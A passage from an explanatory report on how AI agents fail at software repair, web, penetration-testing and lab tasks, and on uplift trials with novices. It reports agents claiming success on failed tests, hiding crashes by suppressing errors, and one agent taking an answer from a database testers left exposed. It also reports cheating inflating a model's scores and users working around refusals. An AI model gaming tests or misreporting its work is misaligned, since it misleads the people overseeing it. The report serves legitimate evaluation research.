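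About 65 per cent of cases were attributed to flawed reasoning, 25 per cent to gaps in knowledge and 10 per cent to trouble with the environment, which includes errors in using tools. Typically, an agent settled on an approach that did not work and kept making nearly identical edits. Failed attempts took on average 3.5 times as many steps as successful ones. On harder faults, failures shifted from finding the faulty code to testing and revising the repair. For one agent, the share of failures at that later stage rose from 27 per cent on easy faults to 64 per cent on hard ones.

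About nine failures in ten would be beyond a novice if flawed reasoning and missing knowledge both count as cognitive deficits, but mistakes in reasoning vary widely in difficulty. Some agents misread test output and announced success although the test had plainly failed, and a novice who read the output could have corrected them. A novice can also see that an agent is making the same edit for the fifth time, but may not know what it should do instead. Other mistakes look like successful repairs. One agent made a crash disappear by suppressing the error message instead of removing the cause. Another repaired the file in which a program crashed, when the fault lay in a different file that had passed it bad data. A novice would probably accept both repairs, whereas an experienced programmer who read the code would have a good chance of rejecting them.

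Liu and colleagues tested their diagnosis by adding a reviewer, a second agent that criticised the first. The working agent had to consult the reviewer before exploring the code and before writing a repair, and the reviewer also checked the record of the run at intervals. Together they solved 24 (22.2 per cent) of 108 faults that the original agent had failed to solve. A single agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer model, solved seven.

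The reviewer ran on the same model as the working agent, so it knew no more. In one case, the working agent planned to give a database program its security settings as command options, and the reviewer told it where the program actually reads them. Liu and colleagues had attributed the original agent's failure on that fault to insufficient domain knowledge, but the model supplied that knowledge when asked to review a plan. Some apparent gaps in knowledge are therefore failures to use it, like those of Ryle's chess pupil, and a partner may be able to close them just by asking the agent to check its plan.

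This result probably overstates what a reviewer adds. Liu and colleagues derived the types of failure from the same sample of faults and explained each type in the reviewer's instructions, so the reviewer had a list of the mistakes to look for. The paper also does not report a second run of the original agent. Agents vary from run to run, so a simple retry might have produced some of the 24 repairs. The newer model's seven successes suggest that luck alone would not have produced 24, but they cannot show how the original agent would have done on a second run. The sample also includes faults that one tool missed and another repaired, so not all of them were "unsolvable", as the paper calls them.

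The reviewer is most like a human partner of equal skill who reads everything and has a list of common mistakes. A novice could use the same list to ask better questions, but could not judge the answers as well as the reviewer did. Even with the reviewer, 84 of the 108 faults remained.

### Faulty commands in simulated attacks

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, built an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. They tested it on a simulated company network, where one model planned the attack and another turned each task into commands. Over six runs of about two hours, 35.9 per cent of the commands were invalid, but the agent still took over at least one user account in every run.

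The agent repaired many of these errors itself. When a tool returned a clear error message, the agent usually corrected the command. If it could not, it reported the problem to the planning model, which often found another way. A password-cracking tool rejected 94 per cent of the agent's attempts, mostly because the input was in the wrong format, and the agent often switched to a different tool. Counting execution failures would therefore exaggerate how much they held the agent back and how much a partner could help by fixing them.

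The errors that the agent could not repair often had misleading messages. Several security tools report a wrong password or a badly written address as a network fault. A novice would probably believe the message and look for a network problem, so even these plain execution failures need an expert who has used the tool. The planning model also sometimes sent the other model instructions to work on a piece of data without including the data. That is a fault in the scaffold, and a novice who had the transcript could fix it by copying in the missing text.

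Experts may not make up for every failure of judgement, either. In each run, the planning model fixated on one line of attack, giving the other model the same task more than five times in a row and leaving promising leads unused. Professional testers described the same habit in themselves in an earlier interview study by Happe and Cito, who still think feedback from an experienced tester may be the best remedy. It is easier to notice that someone else is stuck than that you are, but an expert who finds the same lead promising could make the fixation worse.

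### Attacks that almost worked

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a follow-up report on how to replicate the work, describes how professional testers judged runs from five model configurations. Besides successful attacks and unused leads, the testers marked some attacks as "Almost-There", meaning they would have succeeded with a minimal change. The testers could replay attacks on the test network as well as read the logs. The "Almost-There" category is more relevant than most to what a human partner would add, because it concerns the next step as well as the mistake.

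But the attacks that qualified vary widely. Some agents chose the right method but aimed it at the wrong server or supplied data in the wrong format. Others opened a file that contained a password hint, or a list of accounts with passwords in the descriptions, and missed it. An attentive novice might catch a password in plain view, but would be less likely to recognise a hint. One entry covers agents that could not work out how a stored password had been encrypted, which is not a trivial task for most people. Another covers deceptive emails that got no response because the test network had no outgoing mail server and no real users. The agent made no obvious mistake in that case, and no partner could have changed the result on that network.

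The testers were professionals, so "minimal" means minimal for an expert. If novices had marked the same runs, the category would probably have been smaller, because they would have missed some of the near misses. Happe and Cito list the patterns in the replication report without counting them, so we can't tell from the list what share of failures an expert or a novice partner would make up for.

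### Instructions, plans and speed

Some command errors come from gaps in the scaffold's instructions to the model. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested six systems on penetration-testing tasks, with human operators who stepped in when necessary. Syntax errors and invented commands were most persistent in systems whose instructions did not prepare the model for the tools it had to use. A system that retrieved reference material before writing commands made fewer such errors. Better instructions would therefore remove some of these failures without a human partner, but not all, because some models repeated an error after receiving feedback that should have corrected it.

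All six systems failed every task that required intercepting traffic between two machines. Huang and colleagues blame the systems' reliance on text descriptions of the network, their lack of direct control over it and their inability to react within a fraction of a second. Some models also chose methods that the network's defences already blocked. A novice could not make up for any of this. An expert could choose a better method and operate the fast tools directly, but would then be doing the hard part of the task. The figures for human help show no interventions on these tasks, so the zero success rate does not measure what an expert could have achieved with the systems.

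Newer models still make mistakes with commands. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, in two simulated company networks. The agent already controlled one computer and had to reach a protected file on another. In each run, it followed an expert's plan, wrote its own plan or worked from the objective alone. In the simpler network, three of the five models completed all nine steps of the expert's plan. In the harder one, no model completed more than six of the ten steps, even with the plan. These figures come from the best run in each setting, so typical runs went worse.

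Mamun and colleagues attribute the failures largely to fragile commands, an unstable environment and errors in tracking passwords and what the agent had already done. Reasoning errors dominated in software repair, and the difference is partly a result of the study's design. When an expert writes the plan, the model has fewer chances to plan badly, so the remaining failures are more likely to be in execution. A careful novice could list which password belongs to which account and restart a program that had crashed. But an unstable environment may also need someone who understands why it is unstable.

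A failed step does not always stop an attack. In one run, Opus 4.5 completed all but one of the 20 tasks in its plan. It never obtained the administrator's password, which the plan treated as necessary, but it reached the protected file by another route. A reader who saw only the failed step might have taken it for a lack of skill that would stop the attack. Mamun and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, in which agents retried a step many times with small variations and used up their budget. One step took nine attempts before the model that judged progress accepted the result.

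### Do readers agree on the cause?

Researchers usually measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two raters agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 20 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Liu and colleagues report values between 0.72 and 0.77 for the type of failure and the step at which the run went decisively wrong, which is good for judgements of this kind. They report no kappa for the split between flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and environmental trouble, which matters most for human partners. The database example shows why raters might disagree about that split. Lu and colleagues settled their categories by discussion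 and do not report a measure of agreement.

Language models cannot yet reliably replace human readers. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked several models to identify the cause of failed runs, and the best, GPT-5.1, was right only 18.15 per cent of the time. The researchers got better results with a system that turns the transcript into a structured map of steps and then checks it against rules. Depending on the underlying model, the system found the faulty step in 25 to 78 per cent of runs by automatically generated agent systems, but in only 22 to 34 per cent of runs by hand-built ones.

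Bi and colleagues also point out that the first mistake in a transcript may not have caused the failure, since capable agents often repair early errors. Unlike masking, where one mistake hides another, the problem here is that a visible mistake draws attention although it did no lasting damage. To get failures with a known cause, they inserted faults that made successful runs fail. A diagnosis can then be checked against that cause, but inserted faults may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

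### What would have happened after the repair

Even if every reader agreed on why a run failed, the transcript wouldn't show what the agent would have done after the error was fixed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and readers judge 70 per cent of the 60 failures to be easily fixed, the share that OpenAI reported from METR's work on o1. If a partner fixed the errors in all 42 of those runs, the total number of successes could be anywhere from 40 to 82, depending on what the agent did next. In METR's small experiment with GPT-4o, four of ten repaired runs succeeded. At that rate, the total would be about 57.

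When METR tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, it declined to state an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had raised its scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. METR therefore could not conclude from the low scores that the model was safe, though it did not conclude that the model was dangerous either.

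How runs are scored can matter as much as reading their transcripts. For example, METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from about 11.3 hours to more than 270 when cheating counted as success. A careful reader can find the cheating in the transcripts but must still decide how to score it. Someone who wants a harmful result won't mind that an agent broke a test's rules, though a bug it exploited in the test environment may not exist in a real target. If a developer promised to add safeguards once a model could do a 40-hour task half the time, the same runs would put GPT-5.6 Sol far above that threshold if cheating counted as success and well below it otherwise.

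## What happens when a person or a program supplies the part that failed

Transcripts cannot show how a run would have gone if a mistake had been fixed, so some researchers test this directly. They keep the same model, replace one part of its work, such as the plan or the commands, with a correct version, and measure how much the success rate rises. The larger the rise, the more that part was holding the agent back.

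In the library example, the agent got past the file in half its runs and then chose the right comparison in 40 per cent of those, so it succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Someone who always opened the file for it would raise its success rate to 40 per cent, and someone who always supplied the comparison would raise it to 50. Doing both would add 80 points, more than the separate gains of 20 and 30 combined, because each correction on its own helps only in runs where the other part goes right. If the agent had got past the file in only 20 per cent of runs, opening the file would add 32 points and supplying the comparison only 12, even though the agent was no better or worse at statistics. An experiment of this kind therefore identifies the bottleneck for one agent on one task, and the same weakness may matter much less for another agent or task.

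The experimenter supplies the part in every run, so the result is roughly the most a partner could add by supplying that part alone, and real partners will usually add less.

### A plan for using websites

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents written plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. Human experts had already marked the intermediate steps each task needed, and the researchers turned these into short plans, which they checked and corrected by hand. With these plans, an agent running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, completed every step in 38.5 per cent of cases and succeeded at the task in 36.4 per cent. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3 per cent.

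When GPT-5 nano wrote its plans in a formal planning language, which requires it to state the conditions and effects of each step, it did only slightly worse with them than with the human experts' plans. A person who gave this agent a good plan and then left would therefore have added little. The agent did less well with plans it wrote in ordinary English. These averaged 5.5 steps, against three in the human plans, and 29 per cent of their steps matched nothing in the experts' plans.

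Most of the agent's problems came after planning. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open did not exist. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that "low-level execution" was the bottleneck, but they use that term more broadly than this report uses "execution failure". An agent that clicks a button to no effect may have misread the page, which is a failure of understanding. A three-step plan also leaves many decisions to whoever carries it out.

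The researchers also varied how the agent expressed its actions. When it had to write out each action in full, 34 per cent were invalid, for example because they referred to a button that was not there. When it chose from a numbered list of valid actions, the figure fell to 2 per cent. But when the agent was unsure what to do, it tended to pick arbitrarily from the list, and a partner would probably find an arbitrary but valid click harder to spot than an error message.

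When the model revised its plan once after a failed attempt, using what it had found on the site, substantially more of its steps worked. This suggests that a partner would help more by staying to adjust the plan than by supplying a perfect one at the start, though the study tested only revisions by the model.

The figures may not carry over to stronger agents. All three models were small and cheap, and they worked from text descriptions of the pages, which may have caused some of the misreadings. GPT-5 nano also judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers checked only a sample.

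### Ready-made steps for attacking a network

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates red teaming, a form of penetration testing. The model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning the network or moving to another computer, and ordinary programs, instead of the model, run the commands for the chosen task.

The researchers tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers. They counted a network as a success if the system reached at least one important file or computer in any of five attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks. The best alternative succeeded in 3. It used the same model, with instructions that a security expert had helped to write, but the model had to produce its own commands. The measure is lenient, since Incalmo reached every important target in only 9 networks. But Incalmo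 was reliable, succeeding on all five attempts in 28 networks, while the alternative did so in none.

Besides the five broad tasks, Incalmo provides a record of what the agent has learned about the network and suggests routes through it. Singer and colleagues therefore removed these parts separately, testing ten models on ten of the networks. Without the record and the suggested routes, each model succeeded in one to five fewer networks. Without the five broad tasks, but with the record and the routes, every model failed in every network. The models could still call 19 prepared low-level actions, so they did not have to write commands from scratch, but correct commands alone were not enough. The broad tasks also contained the knowledge of how to combine small actions into a step that works.

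Incalmo probably supplied some of the judgement about what to do next, as well as the commands. In the transcripts, across models and networks, 47 to 90 per cent of what the alternative system did was irrelevant to the attack, while wrong commands spoiled only 6 to 41 per cent of the relevant tasks. A reader could reasonably conclude that the models mainly lacked judgement. Yet Sonnet 4 chose well enough when it had only five broad tasks to choose from, which left less room for irrelevant choices.

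The researchers also tried having a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carry out the broad tasks. When it replaced all five programs, the system failed in all three networks they tried, but the system succeeded in all three when the model replaced only the program for moving between computers. Small weaknesses can add up over a long task. If each of five steps works 70 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works about 17 per cent of the time, but if four of the steps never fail, it works 70 per cent of the time.

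A person who only types in the commands an AI system recommends makes up for very little. PentestGPT, one of the comparison systems, recommends commands for a person to enter, and the researchers entered them. Running on GPT-4o, it gave up after six commands at most. At one point it advised looking for vulnerabilities but did not suggest how. A security expert could have filled that gap, but the researchers were testing the system and only followed its advice.

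In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the planning model did not seem to understand that a scan from inside a network can reveal things that a scan from outside cannot. An expert partner could point this out in a sentence, but a novice probably would not know it. None of the simulated networks was defended, and all the weaknesses were publicly known, so the success rates are weak evidence of how attacks on a well-defended organisation would go.

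### A target to attack

The agents in Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* could carry out attacks but did worse when they had to decide where to attack. Irregular, a laboratory that tests the security of AI models, ran the study with Wiz, a cloud-security company. They built ten practice websites as capture-the-flag exercises, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident. An experienced tester solved all ten, and then agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked the sites one at a time.

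All three models solved the same nine sites. Each success cost less than a dollar in most cases and never more than ten dollars. On three of the nine sites, the models succeeded in only 30 to 60 per cent of runs. Irregular counted these as solved because an attacker can cheaply try again. At a success rate of 30 per cent, an attacker making five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83 per cent of the time.

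The companies then gave the agents only the domain that hosted all the sites and told them to look for weaknesses anywhere on it. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between one and ten dollars. They jumped between sites, tested for superficial problems and were less likely to pursue a promising lead in depth. The human tester had narrowed the search in response to interesting signs.

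At other times the agents kept to one approach for too long. One site had a publicly accessible folder with a common name. The agents wrote their own lists of names to try instead of using standard tools, and when a list lacked the right name, they moved on to elaborate attacks and never found the folder. To solve the one site that defeated every agent, they would have had to search public code repositories for leaked passwords, but none considered this and all kept attacking the site directly.

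The companies also describe a real incident in which Wiz's software raised an alert about a customer's computer. Investigators gave an agent three directories from an initial search. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, all aimed at those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched with a much longer list of names and found the cause in about five minutes. The comparison is unfair to the agent because the investigator had watched it fail and knew where not to look. Still, the three directories seem to have made the agent's search too narrow. A partner who supplies a wrong or incomplete lead can therefore do harm, and a novice is more likely to supply one.

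Irregular sums up the difference as "AI iterates; humans pivot", but one agent in the study did change direction. After its attacks on a website failed, it explored the test environment, found a database that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and took the answer from there.

Both companies could benefit commercially from evidence that AI attacks are a serious threat and from evidence that human experts are still needed. Wiz sells security software, including the product that raised the alert. Irregular works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and has raised 80 million dollars from investors, according to CTech's news article *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets*. The report doesn't give the number of runs or the number of sites solved in the wider search, so an outsider can't check how large the drop was. The CTech headline says that AI can crack such targets "only with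 human guidance", which goes further than the results, since the agents in the wider search still found several answers.

### Advice from people

In the experiments described so far, researchers had prepared the missing part in advance. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) instead let an agent ask a person for help during the task. The agent played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things from them. The ten people who answered its questions all had experience with the game. When a step had failed more than three times, the software stopped the agent and asked the person what to do, so the person did not have to notice the problem.

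| Help available | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks | Player's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 10% | – |
| Player reads the log and gives advice | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| A trained model questions the player and turns the answers into a plan | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

On hard tasks, plain advice accounted for 58 of the 72 points gained. The trained model added the other 14 and cut the player's time by about three quarters. Wang and colleagues had trained it on general question answering, with nothing about Minecraft, so it made better use of the player's knowledge without knowing more about the game itself.

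The agent did not know the rule that mining stone requires a pickaxe, or that the best way to find stone is to dig down. A player can explain either in a sentence. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge. The experiment probably exaggerates how much advice helps agents in general, because the researchers made the test strict by removing the agent's memory of past successes and its access to exact locations in the game. The agent also could not look up the rules. A guide to the game would have supplied the pickaxe rule, but not advice suited to where the agent was standing.

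Advice is harder to apply when the fault lies in the structure of a plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied plans that divide a question among several agents, with the answer from one step feeding into the next. The researchers broke 200 correct plans in specified ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, then gave a language model an exact instruction for undoing each fault. The model either rewrote the whole plan or rewrote only the faulty region without seeing the rest. On the arithmetic problems, the researchers ran the revised plans and checked the answers.

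| Fault in the plan | Correct answers after rewriting the whole plan | Correct answers after rewriting only the faulty region |
|---|---|---|
| A step has the wrong description | 86% | 90% |
| A step goes to the wrong agent | 86% | 80% |
| A step is missing | 86% | 13% |
| One step has become two parallel steps | 76% | 2% |
| Average over all five kinds of fault | 84% | 55% |

Local repair worked when the fault lay inside a single step. It usually failed when the repair changed how steps fitted together, because the rewritten region no longer matched the steps around it. Part of the problem was missing information, since the average rose to 66 per cent when the model could see the whole plan but still rewrote only the faulty region. Rewriting the whole plan sometimes changed steps that had been correct.

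In a study by He and colleagues, 13 people at an industrial research laboratory were asked to repair faulty plans with two versions of an editing tool. One version added features such as rewriting a selected region or automatically splitting a step. These features reduced effort but did not produce better plans. Participants told the system what to change in 169 of their 178 written messages. In the other nine, they described a problem and left the repair to the system. They therefore mostly supplied the repair themselves, which requires more understanding than noticing that something looks wrong.

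Participants also checked less as the session went on. By the end, some accepted intermediate answers that merely looked plausible. One person's chance of noticing a fault, *n* in the notice-and-repair model, can therefore change during a task. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, and the participants used language models at least daily and said they usually verified the output. A less careful partner on a longer task would probably miss more.

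### Which missing parts a partner could supply

The agents' main weakness differed by setting. Web agents struggled to choose what to click, so a good plan helped them little. Agents attacking a network needed dependable steps and a short list of options. In the Wiz and Irregular study, the agents could carry out most attacks but did worse when they had to choose the targets. An expert's plan was enough for most of Mamun and colleagues' models in a simple network but for none in a harder one. Because both the main weakness and the value of the same kind of help varied, these results do not give a fixed list of weaknesses that a partner can make up for.

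None of the experiments used novices as partners, so the judgements below are inferences from what each missing part required.

| Missing part | Could a novice supply it? | Could an expert supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The right action on an ordinary website | Yes, since most people can use one | Yes |
| Dependable attack steps | No, but could run software that contains them | Yes, or could write the software |
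| A website that is worth attacking | Can name one, but seldom knows if it has a weakness | Often |
| A new direction after a dead end | May notice the repetition, but seldom knows where else to look | Usually |
| Rules and tactics of a game | Only by looking them up, and must know what to look for | Yes |
| The repair of a plan whose steps do not fit together | Rarely | Yes, if they read the whole plan |

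On ordinary websites, a novice can make up for nearly all of the agent's mistakes. But, like the expert in the library example, the novice could usually have done the task alone, so the agent's main benefit would be saving time.

Software could make up for what novices lacked in the network experiment. A novice could not have written Incalmo's programs, but an expert only has to write them once, and a novice who obtained such a system would benefit from the expert's work without needing the same skill. Singer and colleagues released Incalmo so that organisations could test their own networks. The notice-and-repair model leaves out this possibility because it assigns each repair to a person. An inability argument that relies on novices being unable to repair a fault would also have to assume that no available software repairs it for them.

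The value of naming a target for an agent is easy to misjudge, because every practice website was certain to contain a weakness. Naming a site therefore also told the agent that there was something to find. A novice who picks a real website at random doesn't know whether it has a weakness. Attempts are cheap, so someone could partly make up for this by running an agent against many sites, but Irregular cautions that scanning at that scale requires a different cost calculation.

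### Whether newer models still need the help

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. *AI Agents vs Humans*, which Wiz published with Irregular, has "in 2026" in its full title, but its tests date from mid-to-late 2025. The companies say that later models can do more on their own. A RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had.

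A newer model could make a supplied part less valuable by learning to do that part itself. With Incalmo's ready-made steps, all ten models succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks, including small models that were already old at the time. Small models with Incalmo did better in nine of the ten networks than larger models that had to write their own commands. A newer model that could write dependable commands would gain less from Incalmo, but its users might get much the same results as users of an older model could already get with the right software.

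Newer models may outgrow some kinds of help sooner than others. Failing to look up a Minecraft rule or use a standard tool seems easy for a better model or scaffold to fix. Persisting with a failed approach may be harder to fix, because the agent has to recognise that its own method is the problem. Liu and colleagues' reviewing model made only some progress on this in software repair, even with a list of common mistakes to look for. Starace also found that stronger models did not depend less on the scaffold, which gives little reason to expect that better models will soon make the supplied parts unnecessary.

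## Trials of novices working with AI in the laboratory and in hacking exercises

Researchers who supply the part that an agent gets wrong have already found the mistake, but ordinary users have to find it themselves, and novices may not. Two randomised uplift trials, one in a biology laboratory and one with hacking exercises, tested this more directly. Access to a model did not clearly raise the number of people who completed the whole task in either trial.

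In both trials the models gave advice and people did the work, so a mistyped command or a badly measured sample was usually the participant's mistake. The trials are therefore better evidence of whether novices can make up for wrong advice than of how agents fail when they carry out tasks themselves.

### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease.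 The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring an amount of RNA.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous answers. The other 76 participants could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

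Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without.

| Task | Succeeded with models and internet | Succeeded with internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

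The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance: chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the models' favour about 6 per cent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80 per cent with models against 63 per cent without, and was significant at the 5 per cent level. This evidence is weaker than it looks because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

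Part of the apparent gain in producing the virus came from an earlier task. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, and more people with models than without succeeded at this. Of those who succeeded, about 26 per cent with models went on to produce the virus, against 21 per cent without.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), and an 85.5 per cent probability that access helps at all. They had not planned this analysis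 before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. A larger share of the group with models reached each step, except the last one in DNA assembly. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. When the researchers analysed each task separately, they estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent that models helped people get further. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

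### Wrong answers that looked right

DNA assembly is the clearest example of a weakness that novices did not make up for. Participants had to work out which of the available DNA fragments and materials belonged together, and the models frequently gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the correct ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, is quoted in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The library's comparison error was similar, a wrong figure stated confidently with no error message.

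The research organisations SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing that held novices back. Many people had expected hands-on skill to be the main barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected this for growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55 per cent of the participants without models managed to grow cells, far more than managed DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lies in making the right choices before the laboratory work starts.

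Growing cells may also have been easier to learn because mistakes are visible. A participant can see that cells are dying, ask the model or search for a likely cause, and try again. In the DNA task, the laboratory sequenced participants' finished products and returned the results within a day. But only those who had finished a product could use this check, and a wrong sequence does not show which earlier choice caused the problem. Feedback this late probably helps a novice less than feedback right after a mistake.

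A text adviser cannot show a novice how to hold a pipette, but the novices made up for this by watching videos. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration conveys sterile technique, or the look of a healthy cell, better than text does. Novices can easily use this remedy because finding a video takes no expertise.

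Between the second and the eighth week, people with models also became more sceptical about how much the models had helped them, while people without models came to think more strongly that models would have helped. The first group had evidently noticed that the advice was unreliable, but a person has to know which particular answer is wrong to request the right materials.

Some participants hardly used the models and others used them constantly, but heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells either. The estimated association was positive but too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit, a modest harm or no effect.

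### Hacking exercises

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the other trial, run at RAND for Britain's AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half had no AI, and the other half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading from the first look at a target to its takeover.

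Most differences on complete chains were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

The gap between novices and technical people fits the pattern in the library example, but the estimates are imprecise. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not, and the margin of error on the 18-point difference between them could be as large as 22 points either way. The margin on the 13-point difference between the two groups' uplifts would be larger, at about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

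They found the strongest uplift for novices on the first questions of each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift and explain it as a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than a boost to every step. The result is hard to interpret because completion rates cannot separate the two. The model may have taught novices basic skills faster than a search engine would have, or it may mainly have kept them from giving up, which a good tutorial or a patient friend might have done equally well.

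In the laboratory, as in the hacking exercises, models helped novices start sooner and get further but did not clearly help them finish. The most likely reason is that a beginner's first problems are common ones, explained many times in a model's training data, while later problems depend on details of the particular target or sample. The hacking exercises used a capture-the-flag format, in which finding the flag confirms that an answer is correct, so participants did not have to judge whether a step had worked. Someone attacking a real network rarely gets such confirmation and might build on a wrong answer.

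Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures also exclude everyone who failed, and the people who succeeded with AI may have differed from those who succeeded without it. For example, if AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI group's average speed even though they had benefited most.

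Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. The trial therefore probably understates what the models could contribute without safeguards, and an inability argument has to hold even in that case. The laboratory trial, which switched off the classifiers, comes closer to what such an argument needs. Refusals are realistic, however, for judging the risk from the products as released.

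The table sets out what the participants in the two trials made up for.

| Weakness of the model | How far novices made up for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot demonstrate a technique | Largely, by watching videos | Both laboratory groups rated video most helpful |
| Gives wrong DNA sequences and materials | Seldom | Requests came sooner but were no more often correct |
| Refuses to answer | Partly, at a cost in time | Many needed repeated follow-ups |
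| Helps less after the first steps of an attack | Hardly at all on the harder chains | Almost nobody finished them |

### Three explanations of a null result

Researchers can get a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference between the groups, for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once. The model's advice may have been wrong, which a better model would fix. Novices may not have noticed that it was wrong, which a more knowledgeable partner would fix. Or too few people may have succeeded for the trial to detect a real gain, which a larger trial would fix.

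Success rates alone cannot separate the first two. Let *c* be the chance that the model's advice on a step is correct, and let *n* and *r* be the partner's chances of noticing and repairing a fault, as in the notice-and-repair model. If the partner never spoils good advice and carries it out properly, the success rate on that step is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *n* × *r*.

Suppose novices working with a model succeed on 40 per cent of tasks. This could happen if the model is right 40 per cent of the time and the novices catch none of its errors, or if it is right only 10 per cent of the time and they repair a third of its errors. A better partner would help most in the first case and a better model in the second, but counting only successes does not show which case applies.

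An expert who reads the conversations can judge whether each piece of advice was correct, which supplies the missing figure. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues therefore gives direct evidence that the models' own errors were part of the problem in the laboratory. But the novices' ignorance may have contributed to those errors, since a model may answer a vague question wrongly and an expert's version of the same question correctly. Hong and colleagues accept that novices may have failed to draw out what the models could do. To test this, someone would have to put the novices' problems to the same models in an expert's words and compare the answers.

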